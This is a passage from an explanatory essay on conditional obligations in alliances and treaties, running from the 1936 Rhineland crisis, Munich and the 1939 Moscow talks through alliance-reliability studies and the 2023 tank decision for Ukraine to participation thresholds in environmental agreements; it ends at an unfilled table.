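Britain eventually dropped its American condition. On 2 March 1936 Anthony Eden, the new foreign secretary, told the committee that Britain would join an oil embargo if the League's other main suppliers and carriers did, whatever the United States decided. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, asked for another attempt at peace first. In April Eden was still telling Parliament that the question had to wait for the committee handling that attempt (Hansard, 1936). The American condition seems to have delayed Britain, but it did not determine French policy, since France found a new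 reason to wait once Britain had dropped it.

### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops in the Rhineland, the region along its borders with France and Belgium. Germany accepted the ban again in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and Britain and Italy guaranteed it. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in about 20,000 soldiers, and about 3,000 of them crossed to the west bank of the Rhine.

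France had to move first if anyone was to push the German troops out, and the treaty did not oblige it to wait for Britain. Article 2, as given in Harvard Law School's *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee*, forbade France and Germany to attack each other but allowed force against a flagrant breach of the ban on troops in the demilitarized zone. The breach had to amount to unprovoked aggression, and the massing of troops in the zone had to make immediate action necessary. France could have argued that both conditions were met, but its case would have been weak because Germany had moved a few battalions into German towns.

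Britain had to help France or Belgium only under certain conditions, and it had a say in whether they were met. The foreign secretary, John Simon, explained this to Parliament in a 1933 speech reprinted in *Dokumente zu den europäischen Paktverhandlungen und zur Wiederherstellung der deutschen Wehrfreiheit* (1935), a collection of treaties and official statements. If the League's Council found a breach of the ban, Britain had to help immediately, but the Council had to be unanimous and Britain had a seat on it. If a breach was too sudden to take to the Council, Britain had to help once it was satisfied that the breach was aggression and needed an immediate answer, a matter on which Simon said "we are the sole judges".

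In May 1935 the German government promised to keep the Locarno treaty for as long as the other parties did. In March 1936 Hitler decided on his own that this condition no longer held, declaring that France had broken the treaty by allying with the Soviet Union. Yet France and the Soviet Union had agreed in writing not to apply their alliance in any way that conflicted with earlier treaty obligations and exposed either of them to sanctions.

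French ministers had expected the move for months, but their army had no plan for a quick, limited advance. Its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, told them that serious action would require mobilisation. His staff estimated that Germany had almost 300,000 soldiers in the zone, but they were counting police and party paramilitaries. An election was weeks away. Flandin went to London to ask for support, and the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, replied that Britain could not risk a war. Many people in Britain thought that Germany was entitled to keep troops on its own soil.

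On 19 March the Council found that Germany had broken the treaty. On Simon's account of the treaty, Britain was now bound to help. Britain agreed to general staff talks with France, and France did not press for an attack. Negotiations for a new agreement with Germany failed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, and in April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its Locarno obligations.

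There is some evidence that France held back because it lacked a partner. A few ministers favoured a military response, and Flandin asked Britain to support sanctions against Germany. In 1923 France had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, without British support and had gained little. Italy, the other guarantor, was under League sanctions, so Britain was the only guarantor whose support France could hope for.

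The evidence that France would not have acted even with British backing is stronger. Britain could not have given the French army a plan within a few days. The Polish historian Stanisław Sierpowski argues in *Bajery o wojnie prewencyjnej po wodzą Marszałka Piłsudskiego* (2026) that the Western powers neither wanted nor planned a war with Germany in 1933, 1936, 1938 or 1939. He points to French pacifism and to a military doctrine built around the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses. By his figures, the First World War had killed more than a tenth of French men and maimed another 11 per cent.

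A French advance might also have gone badly. The German units had orders to fight as they withdrew, contrary to a popular story that they would have left without fighting. France would then have had to hold the territory, perhaps for years, without British help and against a population that saw France as the aggressor.

### Piłsudski's disputed soundings, 1933

According to a well-known story, Marshal Józef Piłsudski, who dominated Poland's government, proposed in 1933 that France and Poland attack Germany before Hitler could rearm. Poland could not have done this alone, so the proposal would have been conditional on France joining. France may seem to have missed a better chance then than in 1936, when it was unwilling to fight.

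Piłsudski did make threatening moves. On 6 March 1933 he landed 120 soldiers at the Polish depot on the Westerplatte, in the mostly German port of Danzig, and he sent envoys to Paris around this time. Sierpowski reports that André François-Poncet, a former French ambassador in Berlin, recalled in 1968 that Piłsudski had made the proposal and that people in France had thought him mad. *The Polish Blitz, More than a Mere Footnote to History* (2009) treats the plan as real and blames its failure on Western appeasement.

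But nobody has found an archival record of the talks. According to Gmurczyk-Wrońska (2019), in *Józef Piłsudski and the Polish-French Alliance (1926–1935)*, the prevailing view is that Piłsudski did raise the idea through his envoys, but only to test the French reaction. Sierpowski, however, argues that the plan cannot be proved or even considered highly probable. By his account, Poles began spreading the story only during the Second World War, while Germany had long used rumours of a Polish attack to justify rearming. A Polish diplomat in Berlin who saw his legation's most secret instructions found no confirmation of a plan, and Jan Szembek, a senior foreign ministry official, never came across any real trace of one.

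Piłsudski's other views also fit the story badly. In 1934, he asked his generals which neighbour was more dangerous. Most named Germany, but he thought it was the Soviet Union. *How the Polish Leader Blackmailed the German Fuhrer* (2026) offers another explanation, that he used the threat of war to pressure Hitler. Poland and Germany signed a declaration of non-violence in January 1934.

Gmurczyk-Wrońska suggests that Piłsudski probably knew France would not agree, and may have sounded it out to cover himself before turning to Germany. If so, his offer depended on a condition he expected to fail. She also writes that in the autumn of 1933 Piłsudski sent the writer Ludwik Morstin to ask what France would do if Germany attacked Poland. France answered that it would send personnel and equipment but would not take an active part in the war. Since France would not promise to fight even if its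 ally were attacked, it was very unlikely to join a preventive war.

### The Soviet–Czechoslovak treaty and Munich

In May 1935 the Soviet Union signed mutual assistance treaties with France and then with Czechoslovakia, already a French ally. Under a protocol to the Soviet–Czechoslovak treaty, printed in the *Dokumente zu den europäischen Paktverhandlungen und zur Wiederherstellung der deutschen Wehrfreiheit*, the duty to help applied only insofar as France also came to the aid of the country under attack.

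The condition protected both sides. The Soviet Union did not have to fight Germany with only a small country beside it, and Czechoslovakia did not have to join a Soviet war that France stayed out of. Repeated French promises were not enough, because the duty began only when France gave help. The duty to help still applied if the League's Council made no recommendation or could not reach a unanimous decision, but the treaty contained no such provision for a case in which France did nothing.

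France's own duty to Czechoslovakia did not depend on the Soviet Union, but French ministers wanted British support, and Britain had made no promise to Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union was therefore waiting for France, which was looking to Britain.

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region that held most of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, publicly repeated that the Soviet Union would help Czechoslovakia if France did. The Soviet Union had no border with Czechoslovakia, so its army would have to cross Poland or Romania. Poland, which had its own claim to Czechoslovak territory, refused. A Romanian foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, had sought an agreement to let Soviet troops through, but his king had dismissed him in 1936.

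For a few days it seemed the conditions might be met. France called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, and on 26 September the British Foreign Office announced that Britain and Russia would certainly stand by France if it went to war for Czechoslovakia. Then Hitler offered a conference. Britain, France, Germany and Italy met in Munich on 29 and 30 September and agreed that Germany should have the Sudetenland. Neither Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet Union took part in the talks.

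The protocol cannot explain why France gave way, since the French promise came first. French leaders had more immediate worries. The head of the French air force warned that Germany would destroy his force within weeks, and British military chiefs had advised in March that nothing could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. The Munich agreement was also popular, with 57 per cent approving and 37 per cent not approving in one of the first French opinion polls. British hesitation mattered too, but when Britain finally promised to stand by France, French leaders still preferred the conference.

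Soviet intentions are harder to judge. The Soviet Union moved large forces towards its western border in late September, which suggests it had not ruled out fighting. But it had agreed no route for them, and Stalin's purges had removed much of its officer corps. The promise also carried little risk while France seemed likely to back down. The protocol limited the Soviet Union's obligation but left it free to help without France, which it did not do. Since France never acted, nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have kept its word.

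A war in 1938 might not have saved Czechoslovakia. The country had a well-equipped army and strong fortifications facing Germany, but Hitler had annexed Austria in March, which exposed Czechoslovakia's long, poorly defended southern border.

### The Moscow talks of 1939 and the guarantee to Poland

Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939. On 31 March Britain promised to help Poland if Germany threatened its independence and the Poles resisted. The pledge did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. In an article, the former prime minister David Lloyd George criticised Neville Chamberlain's government for giving guarantees to Poland and other countries before securing an agreement with Russia. Soviet newspapers printed the article, according to Papers Past's *Talks in Moscow*.

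There was a strategic case for his criticism. If Germany attacked through Poland, Britain would be at war with it by the time German troops reached the Soviet border. Stalin could count on this without promising anything in return, just as a partner in the prisoner's dilemma can free-ride on an unconditional pledge. But Chamberlain wanted to deter Hitler quickly, and waiting for a Soviet signature would have left Poland exposed. The Polish government also objected to being linked with Moscow.

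Britain and France spent the spring and summer of 1939 negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union. In August they sent military missions to settle how the three countries would fight, and the talks opened on 12 August. Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, asked whether his troops could cross Poland and Romania to reach the Germans. He would not go on without an answer, so Poland had to agree before the Soviet Union would commit itself.

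The question should not have surprised the visitors, because the French mission's instructions noted that Poland would certainly refuse to let the Red Army cross its territory. General Joseph Doumenc, who led the mission, complained before leaving that he was going to Moscow empty-handed. Poland did refuse, because its leaders feared that Soviet troops would never leave. France pressed them to change their minds, and on 21 August the French prime minister authorised Doumenc to sign the best agreement he could get. By then Germany had offered Stalin a treaty, which he accepted on 23 August along with a secret agreement to divide Poland.

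In Papers Past's *Farewells in Moscow*, a report from three days later, Voroshilov blames the failure of the talks on the dispute over passage. He explained that the Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so it could help only if its troops crossed Poland. Papers Past's *Anglo-French Rebuff* adds his complaint that Poland had refused Soviet military aid. The military need for passage was real, and the Soviet delegation had offered 120 infantry divisions, while Britain could send only a few to France when war began. But the Soviet government had been exploring a deal with Germany while it negotiated with Britain and France. Germany was offering it territory and a chance to stay out of the war, so the Soviet Union might not have joined the alliance even if Poland had let Soviet troops through.

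Britain does not seem to have been in a hurry to meet the Soviet condition either. The head of the British mission, Admiral Reginald Drax, had instructions to go slowly until the political talks produced an agreement, and he arrived without written authority to negotiate. On 13 August the British ambassador in Moscow warned London that the talks would probably only revive Russian fears "that we are not in earnest". Public opposition does not explain the delay, since more than four in five Britons polled that summer wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union. Still, the missions did produce a draft military pact, which appears in the contents list of the British record at History Commons.

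The two sides began arguing over who was to blame almost immediately. Carley's *Fiasco* (2020) gives the Soviet view of the negotiations and describes a white paper that the British government prepared to blame Moscow for their failure. France objected, and Britain never published it. The Red Army's passage through Poland was a real obstacle that Britain and France addressed too late, but it also gave Stalin a respectable reason to take the German offer. Even a signed alliance might not have stopped Hitler. The Red Army's poor showing against Finland that winter suggests it would have struggled to save Poland.

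On 22 August, with news of the German–Soviet treaty public, Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that the treaty did not change Britain's obligation to Poland (ibiblio, *Developments Leading Immediately to the Outbreak of Hostilities*). Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later without the Soviet partner they had wanted. They had no way to get troops to Poland, and the French army made only a brief advance into western Germany. Soviet troops entered Poland from the east on 17 September, and the last large Polish force surrendered in early October.

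## How alliances write and keep conditional obligations

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two dangers in alliances, abandonment and entrapment. A state is abandoned when its ally breaks its word, and entrapped when its ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. Britain had refused earlier that year to promise Czechoslovakia help, partly because the promise would have let another government decide when Britain went to war. People who draft alliance treaties deal with both dangers mainly through the condition that sets when the duty to fight begins.

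A narrow condition protects the state making a promise but leaves its partner less secure. In 1954 the United States joined a pact for the defence of Southeast Asia (SEATO), but limited its own duty to fight to cases of "communist aggression". Pakistan also joined, though its main enemy was India. Under that limit, the pact could not oblige the United States to fight India, so it did nothing for Pakistan in the war it was most likely to have. An enemy can read such a treaty and see which attacks it leaves out. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) uses the SEATO example to show that limits reduce the risk of having to break a promise but weaken deterrence.

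Chiba and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the defence pacts in a large dataset of alliances apply only in stated circumstances, such as a war with a particular enemy or in a particular place. Other treaties promise only talks. In 1912, Britain and France agreed to discuss joint action if war threatened, while their general staffs went on planning for it. About a third of the alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 that required military coordination against an enemy promised only consultation. Democracies are especially likely to use both kinds of limit when they ally with one another. Chiba and colleagues think this is because voters punish leaders who break promises, so leaders are careful about what they sign.

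Vague wording can serve the same purpose as a narrow condition. The same treaty text has to give a state leverage over both its ally and its enemy. Snyder observes that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives the state more leverage over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more over the enemy.

Entrapment may be rarer than states' careful drafting of their promises suggests. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* concludes that scholars have not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by an American promise. American commitments did contribute to wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, but mostly because Washington wanted to protect its reputation or had adopted an ally's interests as its own. This could mean that the fear of entrapment is exaggerated, or equally that careful drafting prevents it.

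### Following an ally, or leaving the work to others

Some states follow an ally into a war regardless of what their treaty requires, and others stay out even when they have strong reasons to fight. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) try to explain which of these will happen. They start from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that a world of several roughly equal great powers is prone to both failures.

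Waltz's example of "chain-ganging" is the outbreak of war in 1914. If Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had to follow France for a similar reason. A state in that position cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of the war. Suppose the state would lose 10 points if its ally were defeated and 6 if it fought alongside the ally. It will fight no matter who started the war. The ally knows this, so a clause that excludes wars the ally starts has no effect.

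A state is "buck-passing" when it free-rides on its partners' efforts to stop a rising power, either to avoid the burden or because it hopes to come out stronger when the others have exhausted one another. Waltz uses the 1930s as his example.

Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what governments believed about war. Before 1914, governments thought the attacker had the advantage. A country under attack might fall within weeks, so its allies had to join at once or lose it. By the 1930s, they thought the defender had the advantage and that fighting would be long and costly. They expected an ally to hold out for a while on its own, so letting it take the first blows seemed safe. Both beliefs were wrong. The armies of 1914 soon got stuck in trenches, and France fell in six weeks in 1940. Christensen and Snyder trace the mistakes to relations between soldiers and politicians and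 to the lessons each generation drew from its formative experiences.

The theory fits the two wars well, but it was designed to explain them, and its real-world predictions are presented as probabilistic. Still, its implication for treaty drafting seems sound: a condition on help can restrain an ally only if the state that set it could accept the consequences of staying out.

### Firm, conditional and uncertain promises

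In *Constructing International Security*, Benson classifies 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on an ally. In 74, the parties promised to defend the ally unconditionally. In 139, they promised help only if a state outside the alliance started the fighting. The remaining 46 were ambiguous because no party had an automatic duty to join an ally's war. Benson calls the 139 alliances conditional, but their condition is only a trigger, because it concerns who started the war.

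He attributes the variety to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences. An ally with a guarantee may provoke its enemy, hoping to win concessions. The state giving the guarantee therefore has to address both the ally and its enemy, and a small example shows how it might do so.

Suppose A is considering a promise to B, whose rival is C. If B picks a fight with C, it gains 3 when A joins in and loses 6 when A stays out. If C attacks B, it gains 4 when A stays out and loses 6 when A joins in. Let q be the chance that A will fight. B picks a fight when

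3q − 6(1 − q) > 0, or q > 2/3,

and C attacks when

4(1 − q) − 6q > 0, or q < 2/5.

A promise of certain help leads B to pick a fight, and no promise leads C to attack. If B and C both put the chance of help at one half, neither starts a fight.

This works only if such a middle range exists. If C stood to gain 14 from beating B alone, A would have to make its intervention at least 70 per cent likely to deter C, and at that level B would pick a fight. A then needs a promise that depends on who started the war, and must be able to tell who did. If A misjudges this with probability e, it will intervene against an attack by C with probability 1 − e, so C holds back as long as A is wrong no more than 30 per cent of the time. Benson likewise lists the visibility of hostile acts among the factors that determine which kind of promise a state should choose.

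His main case is the 1954 American treaty with Taiwan. Communist China had begun shelling Quemoy, one of several small islands just off its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government in Taiwan still held. The United States promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but covered the coastal islands only through a phrase about other territories the two governments might agree on. Skirmishes around these islands were frequent, and outsiders could seldom tell who had started them, so a firm promise would have given Chiang a chance to pull the United States into a war on the mainland. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". In secret notes, the Americans also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether to help.

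Schelling cited the same islands as an example to avoid, because a loophole that the enemy can see makes a threat less credible. Benson replies that this leaves out the effect on the ally. The evidence partly supports both. Uncertainty did not deter China from shelling Quemoy again in 1958, but China did not take the island, and the United States and China did not go to war.

### How much choice Article 5 leaves

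The best-known alliance clause is Article 5 of the treaty that created NATO in 1949. The parties agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

The NATO treaty obliges members to assist an ally that is attacked, but each government decides what assistance to give. It could send an army, or it could send medical supplies and argue that nothing more was needed. Western European states had made a much stricter promise a year earlier, in the Brussels Treaty of 1948, to give a victim of attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". American senators would not accept wording that seemed to take the decision to go to war away from Congress, and Article 11 of the NATO treaty adds that members will carry out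 its provisions in accordance with their constitutional processes.

NATO's Article 5 obliges each member to respond to an armed attack on another, whether or not the other members have acted. The Soviet Union's 1935 treaty with Czechoslovakia, by contrast, required it to help only if France did. But NATO members choose their own contributions, so in practice they can still make some of their help conditional. A government that does not want to fight alone can start with a small contribution and add to it as others join.

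NATO first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies shared intelligence, opened their airspace and sent surveillance aircraft to patrol the American coast. Each government decided whether to fight in Afghanistan and with how many troops.

### How often allies keep their word

Political scientists have tried to measure how often allies honour their commitments since around 1980, with very different results. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, compares them. In two early studies, Alan Sabrosky found that allies honoured 27 per cent of their alliances when war came, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 per cent. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) reported 74.5 per cent. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018)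 reported 50 per cent for all alliances and 41 per cent for defence pacts.

The jump from about 25 to 74.5 per cent comes mostly from checking what the treaties required. The early studies measured whether a state had joined its ally's war. But many states had promised only to stay neutral, or to help against some other enemy or in some other region, so they broke no promise by staying out. Leeds and colleagues counted an alliance only if the war had activated its terms. They treated a promise as kept if the ally fought alongside its partner or stayed neutral as promised, and as broken if it fought against its partner or failed to give the help it had pledged. Promises to stay out are presumably easier to keep than promises to fight, which may partly explain the high figure.

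Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same rules as Leeds and colleagues, but their data run to 2003 rather than 1945, so the period covered accounts for most of the remaining difference. Storm's counts of defence pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data show how much changed. The last row of the table follows from the percentages she reports.

| | 1816–1944 | 1945–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence alliances active | 104 | 178 |
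| Share of these that a war put to the test | 53% | 19% |
| Number of tests (some alliances had several) | 59 | 43 |
| Tests in which allies kept their promise | 36 (61%) | 6 (14%) |

The figure of six broken promises in seven overstates how often allies now desert each other, because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 soldiers. In the Quemoy crisis of 1958, the United States supplied Taiwan with air-to-air missiles that helped it win the air battles, landed guns that could fire nuclear shells, and escorted supply boats. China made its ceasefire conditional on an end to the escorts. The dataset lists the American promise as broken, even though the treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger".

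Other entries are odd for different reasons. The United States had promised to defend both Honduras and El Salvador when they fought each other in 1969, so it could not have helped one without failing the other. The Arab League's pact appears seven times and fails every time. This repetition alone does not explain the low figure, because without the Arab League the share of promises kept since 1945 is still only about 17 per cent.

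Storm's more basic objection is that the data leave out the alliances that work best. If an enemy expects the allies to fight, it does not attack, so the alliance is never tested. In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 are 95 per cent reliable and 20 are 30 per cent reliable. If enemies attack one in twenty of the reliable alliances and half of the unreliable ones, there are 4 tests of reliable alliances and 10 of unreliable ones. The allies keep their word in about half of these 14 tests, although the average reliability of all 100 alliances is 82 per cent. NATO does not appear in the post-1945 tests.

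The newest estimate, that about two-thirds of alliances were kept over two hundred years, lies between the extremes. It comes from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), in which Chiba, Johnson and Leeds compared several coding rules. They too find a decline after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, and attribute it to a small number of closely related cases. A fair reading is that allies have usually kept promises that clearly applied, but that nobody knows how far this holds for the alliances that matter most today.

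### Tanks for Ukraine, January 2023

Such statistics cover promises that states made years before a war. Partners also make conditional offers to one another during a war, and one such offer ended in joint action in January 2023.

Ukraine had been asking for Western tanks for months. The obvious choice was the German Leopard 2. More than a dozen European armies owned it, but they could not pass it on without Berlin's consent. Britain promised 14 of its Challenger tanks on 14 January. Germany still held back, and on 18 January a German government source told Reuters that Berlin would release Leopards if the United States sent Abrams tanks.

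The Americans did not want to send Abrams tanks, which Pentagon officials said burned too much fuel and were too hard to maintain. On 20 January Ukraine's supporters met at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, but reached no decision on Leopard tanks. Five days later the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, announced that Germany would send 14 Leopards and let other countries send theirs. The same day, President Joe Biden announced that the United States would send 31 Abrams.

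The evidence that Germany set a condition is weaker than most retellings suggest. Its new defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said on 19 January that he knew of no such link. Scholz said publicly only that Germany would not act alone and would move in step with its allies, above all the United States. Biden denied that Germany had forced his decision. The strongest on-the-record evidence came a month later, when his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told ABC that the Germans had refused to send Leopards until Biden agreed to send Abrams. According to Sullivan, Biden overruled military advice for the sake of unity. Berlin continued to describe the outcome as a joint decision. The claim that Germany set a firm condition therefore rests on anonymous officials and the American account, and no German minister stated such a condition publicly at the time.

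If Sullivan was right, Germany's condition required tanks from the United States in particular, since British tanks had not been enough. The usual explanation is that Scholz feared Russian retaliation against Germany and wanted the strongest nuclear power in the alliance to share the risk. On this account, he feared abandonment, and 31 American tanks could ease that fear despite their doubtful military value.

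It also mattered that Germany required only a promise of American tanks, not their delivery. German Leopards reached Ukraine in late March, while the first Abrams arrived in September. If Scholz had waited for the Abrams to arrive, Ukraine would have fought its summer offensive without German tanks. Biden was also able to meet the condition quickly because he could pay for the tanks with money Congress had already approved. Roosevelt's government, by contrast, had no legal power to limit oil sales to Italy in 1935.

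Germany might have given way anyway. Poland formally requested permission to send its Leopards on 24 January and had hinted that it would send them even without permission, and two of the three parties in Scholz's coalition were in favour. If so, the condition got Ukraine 31 extra tanks and gave Germany some American political cover, but caused a delay.

### The European force for Ukraine

Britain and France have been trying since early 2025 to organise a multinational force that would go to Ukraine after a ceasefire. The plan was at first explicitly conditional on American support. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said in February 2025 that only an American "backstop" could deter Russia from attacking again. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already said that European troops in Ukraine should not have the protection of Article 5. This is consistent with the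 NATO treaty, because the article covers members' territory and their forces in certain areas, which do not include Ukraine.

By late 2026, the planners of a European peacekeeping force in Ukraine had come to expect little or no American support, according to enikos.gr's *Ευρωπαϊκή ειρηνευτική δύναμη στην Ουκρανία*, a Greek summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. The force would operate under French and British command, outside NATO's structures. The planners are even avoiding American technology such as the Starlink satellite network. They have reason to, since the United States abruptly restricted Ukraine's use of the military version of Starlink for about ten days in the autumn. President Donald Trump has ruled out sending American troops.

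The force held its first exercise in Poland, with about 2,800 troops from 11 countries, and 24 countries have pledged to take part, according to YAC News' *Britain and France complete first drill of post-war Ukraine force* (2026). France supplied 1,500 of the troops and Britain 300. The wider group behind the plan, the coalition of the willing, has 37 members. These numbers are a poor guide to which countries would send troops. Poland and Germany both joined the exercise, but both governments say they will not send soldiers to Ukraine, according to Eska's *Koalicja Chętnych dla Ukrainy*, a Polish report from November 2026.

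Dropping the American condition leaves others in place. The troops would deploy only at the Ukrainian government's request, according to Telegraf's *Не миротворцы и не наблюдатели*. They would help rebuild Ukraine's army, make its airspace safer and clear mines from the Black Sea, but would not police the ceasefire. The deployment also depends on there being a ceasefire, which requires Russia's agreement. The pledge is intended to deter a future war, but it gives Russia a reason to prolong the current one, because Russia has repeatedly rejected the presence of Western troops and can keep them out under this plan by continuing to fight.

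In the tank decision, by contrast, the only unmet condition was a promise that a friendly government could make quickly. The Europeans have removed the American condition from their military plans, but they cannot remove it altogether while the United States leads the peace talks. Germany, France and Britain have also backed legally binding guarantees of a response if Russia attacks again, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine*. If a ceasefire comes, each government will have to decide whether to put soldiers within range of the Russian army with only European promises to rely on.

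## Agreements that start or lapse according to who takes part

Germany's reported condition for sending tanks in 2023 concerned a single partner, but a treaty among dozens of governments needs a more general rule. Most environmental treaties use a participation threshold, the number or share of parties that must join before the agreement takes effect. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a survey that found hardly any such treaty without one. Until enough others have joined, a country that has ratified the treaty (formally accepted it as binding) does not have to carry out its main obligations, so it can commit early without the risk of acting alone.

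### Why voluntary treaties stay small

No authority can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stop it from leaving. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994) used two models to study such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

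This example uses payoffs from an experiment by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Six countries each decide whether to make one cut in pollution. A cut takes 10 points from the country that makes it and gives every country, including that one, 4.5 points. A country that acts alone loses 5.5 points, so no country acts. If all six act, each receives 27 points and loses 10, for a gain of 17.

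Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. With two members, each cut is worth 9 to the pair and costs 10, so they do nothing. With three members, each cut is worth 13.5 to the group, so all three act and each gains 3.5. The three outsiders gain 13.5 each without cutting. The treaty stays at three members because no one gains by leaving or joining. A member that left would lose its 3.5, since the other two would then stop cutting, and an outsider that joined would gain 8 instead of 13.5.

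*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, calls this a carrot and a stick, because the coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves. But the threat of doing less works on only a few countries. If a hundred countries faced the same payoffs, the treaty would still have three members, and it would bring the world 3 per cent of what joint action could. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) likewise reports laboratory experiments in which few players joined a coalition that required members to do whatever was best for the group.

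In theory, patient countries that deal with one another repeatedly can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with any country that cheats. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that this result assumes they cannot renegotiate. After a breach, the loyal members would often do better to renegotiate than to punish the cheat at their own expense, so full cooperation may be impossible with three or more parties. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because the penalties needed to prevent free-riding are then too severe to be believable.

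### How a threshold makes each country decisive

Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all six countries join. If the other five have joined, the sixth gets 17 by joining and 0 by refusing, because its refusal stops everyone else from acting. If some other country refuses, the sixth loses nothing by joining. A country therefore doesn't need to be confident in the others before it joins, whereas each country in the locust example had to be two-thirds sure of its neighbour.

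Lower thresholds also make members decisive, as long as exactly the required number join:

| Countries required | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 51 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 68 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 6 | 17 | – | 102 |

With any threshold below six, every country would rather stay out of the agreement. McEvoy points out in a separate paper that players should then hurry to opt out, so that those who have not yet decided must bear the cost.

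Even a country that expects to stay out can have reason to agree to a threshold. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this choice, with countries agreeing on the threshold before deciding whether to join. In the example, an outsider gains 13.5 when three countries act and 22.5 when five do, so it too benefits from a rule that keeps more members in. A country that does not yet know whether it will join has even more reason to want a high threshold. It gains 17 if all six countries are required, but if only three are required, it has an even chance of gaining 3.5 or 13.5, an average of 8.5.

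One drawback of a high threshold is that a country that dislikes the agreement can block it. Suppose the sixth country gets only 1 point from each cut. Joining the other five would leave it 4 points worse off, so it refuses. Under a six-country threshold, everybody then gets nothing. Under a five-country threshold, the others could go ahead without it and gain 12.5 points each.

The other drawback is that a country that does want the agreement can demand payment for signing. If five countries have joined and stand to gain 17 each, the sixth can demand almost that much from each of them. Lowering the threshold by one removes this power but lets one country free-ride.

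A threshold also does not solve the problem of countries waiting for each other to join. If a country is certain that too few others will join, it gets nothing either way, so it may stay out. Gerber and colleagues suggest that this standstill should be fragile, since no country loses by joining.

### A laboratory test

Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower threshold helps. They put 196 students at the University of Hamburg into groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put some or all of them into a common fund, which gave each player in the group 0.4 points for every point in it. Before contributing, players decided whether to join an institution that would force its members to contribute all 20.

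If all four joined, each earned 32. If nobody contributed, each earned 20. If three joined and the fourth kept everything, the members each earned 24 and the outsider earned 44. The three members were still better off than with no institution, but the outsider earned nearly twice as much as each of them.

| Rule | Rounds in which an institution formed | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
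| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, relaxed to three after a failure | 53% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold did not make institutions more common, and the differences in the first column could be chance. Institutions needed fewer volunteers to form, but fewer people volunteered, and the two effects cancelled out. The lower threshold also produced smaller institutions, which explains the lower contributions. Under the three-player rule, people were less willing to join if only three had joined in the previous round.

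McEvoy and colleagues found a similar dislike of free-riders when they let groups of six vote on their own threshold. In half the sessions every contribution was useful, and groups usually required all six members to join. When they did, all six joined 95 per cent of the time. In the other sessions contributions beyond the third were worthless, so a coalition of three was best for the group. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but coalitions formed in only 28 of those. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for that threshold. The experiment had only twelve groups, but it suggests that people will give up money to stop others from free-riding on them.

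Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, reached a less favourable result. They set a minimum size for the project instead of a minimum number of members, and their subjects played only once. The subjects often failed to coordinate, and thresholds that the experimenters imposed at best did not help and often did harm. Groups may need practice before a threshold helps them, but governments do not get ten attempts at the same treaty. The players in Hamburg were also identical, so none had a reason to oppose the agreement.

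### Thresholds and conditions in practice

Real agreements differ in whom they count and in what happens to those who stay out.

| Agreement | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
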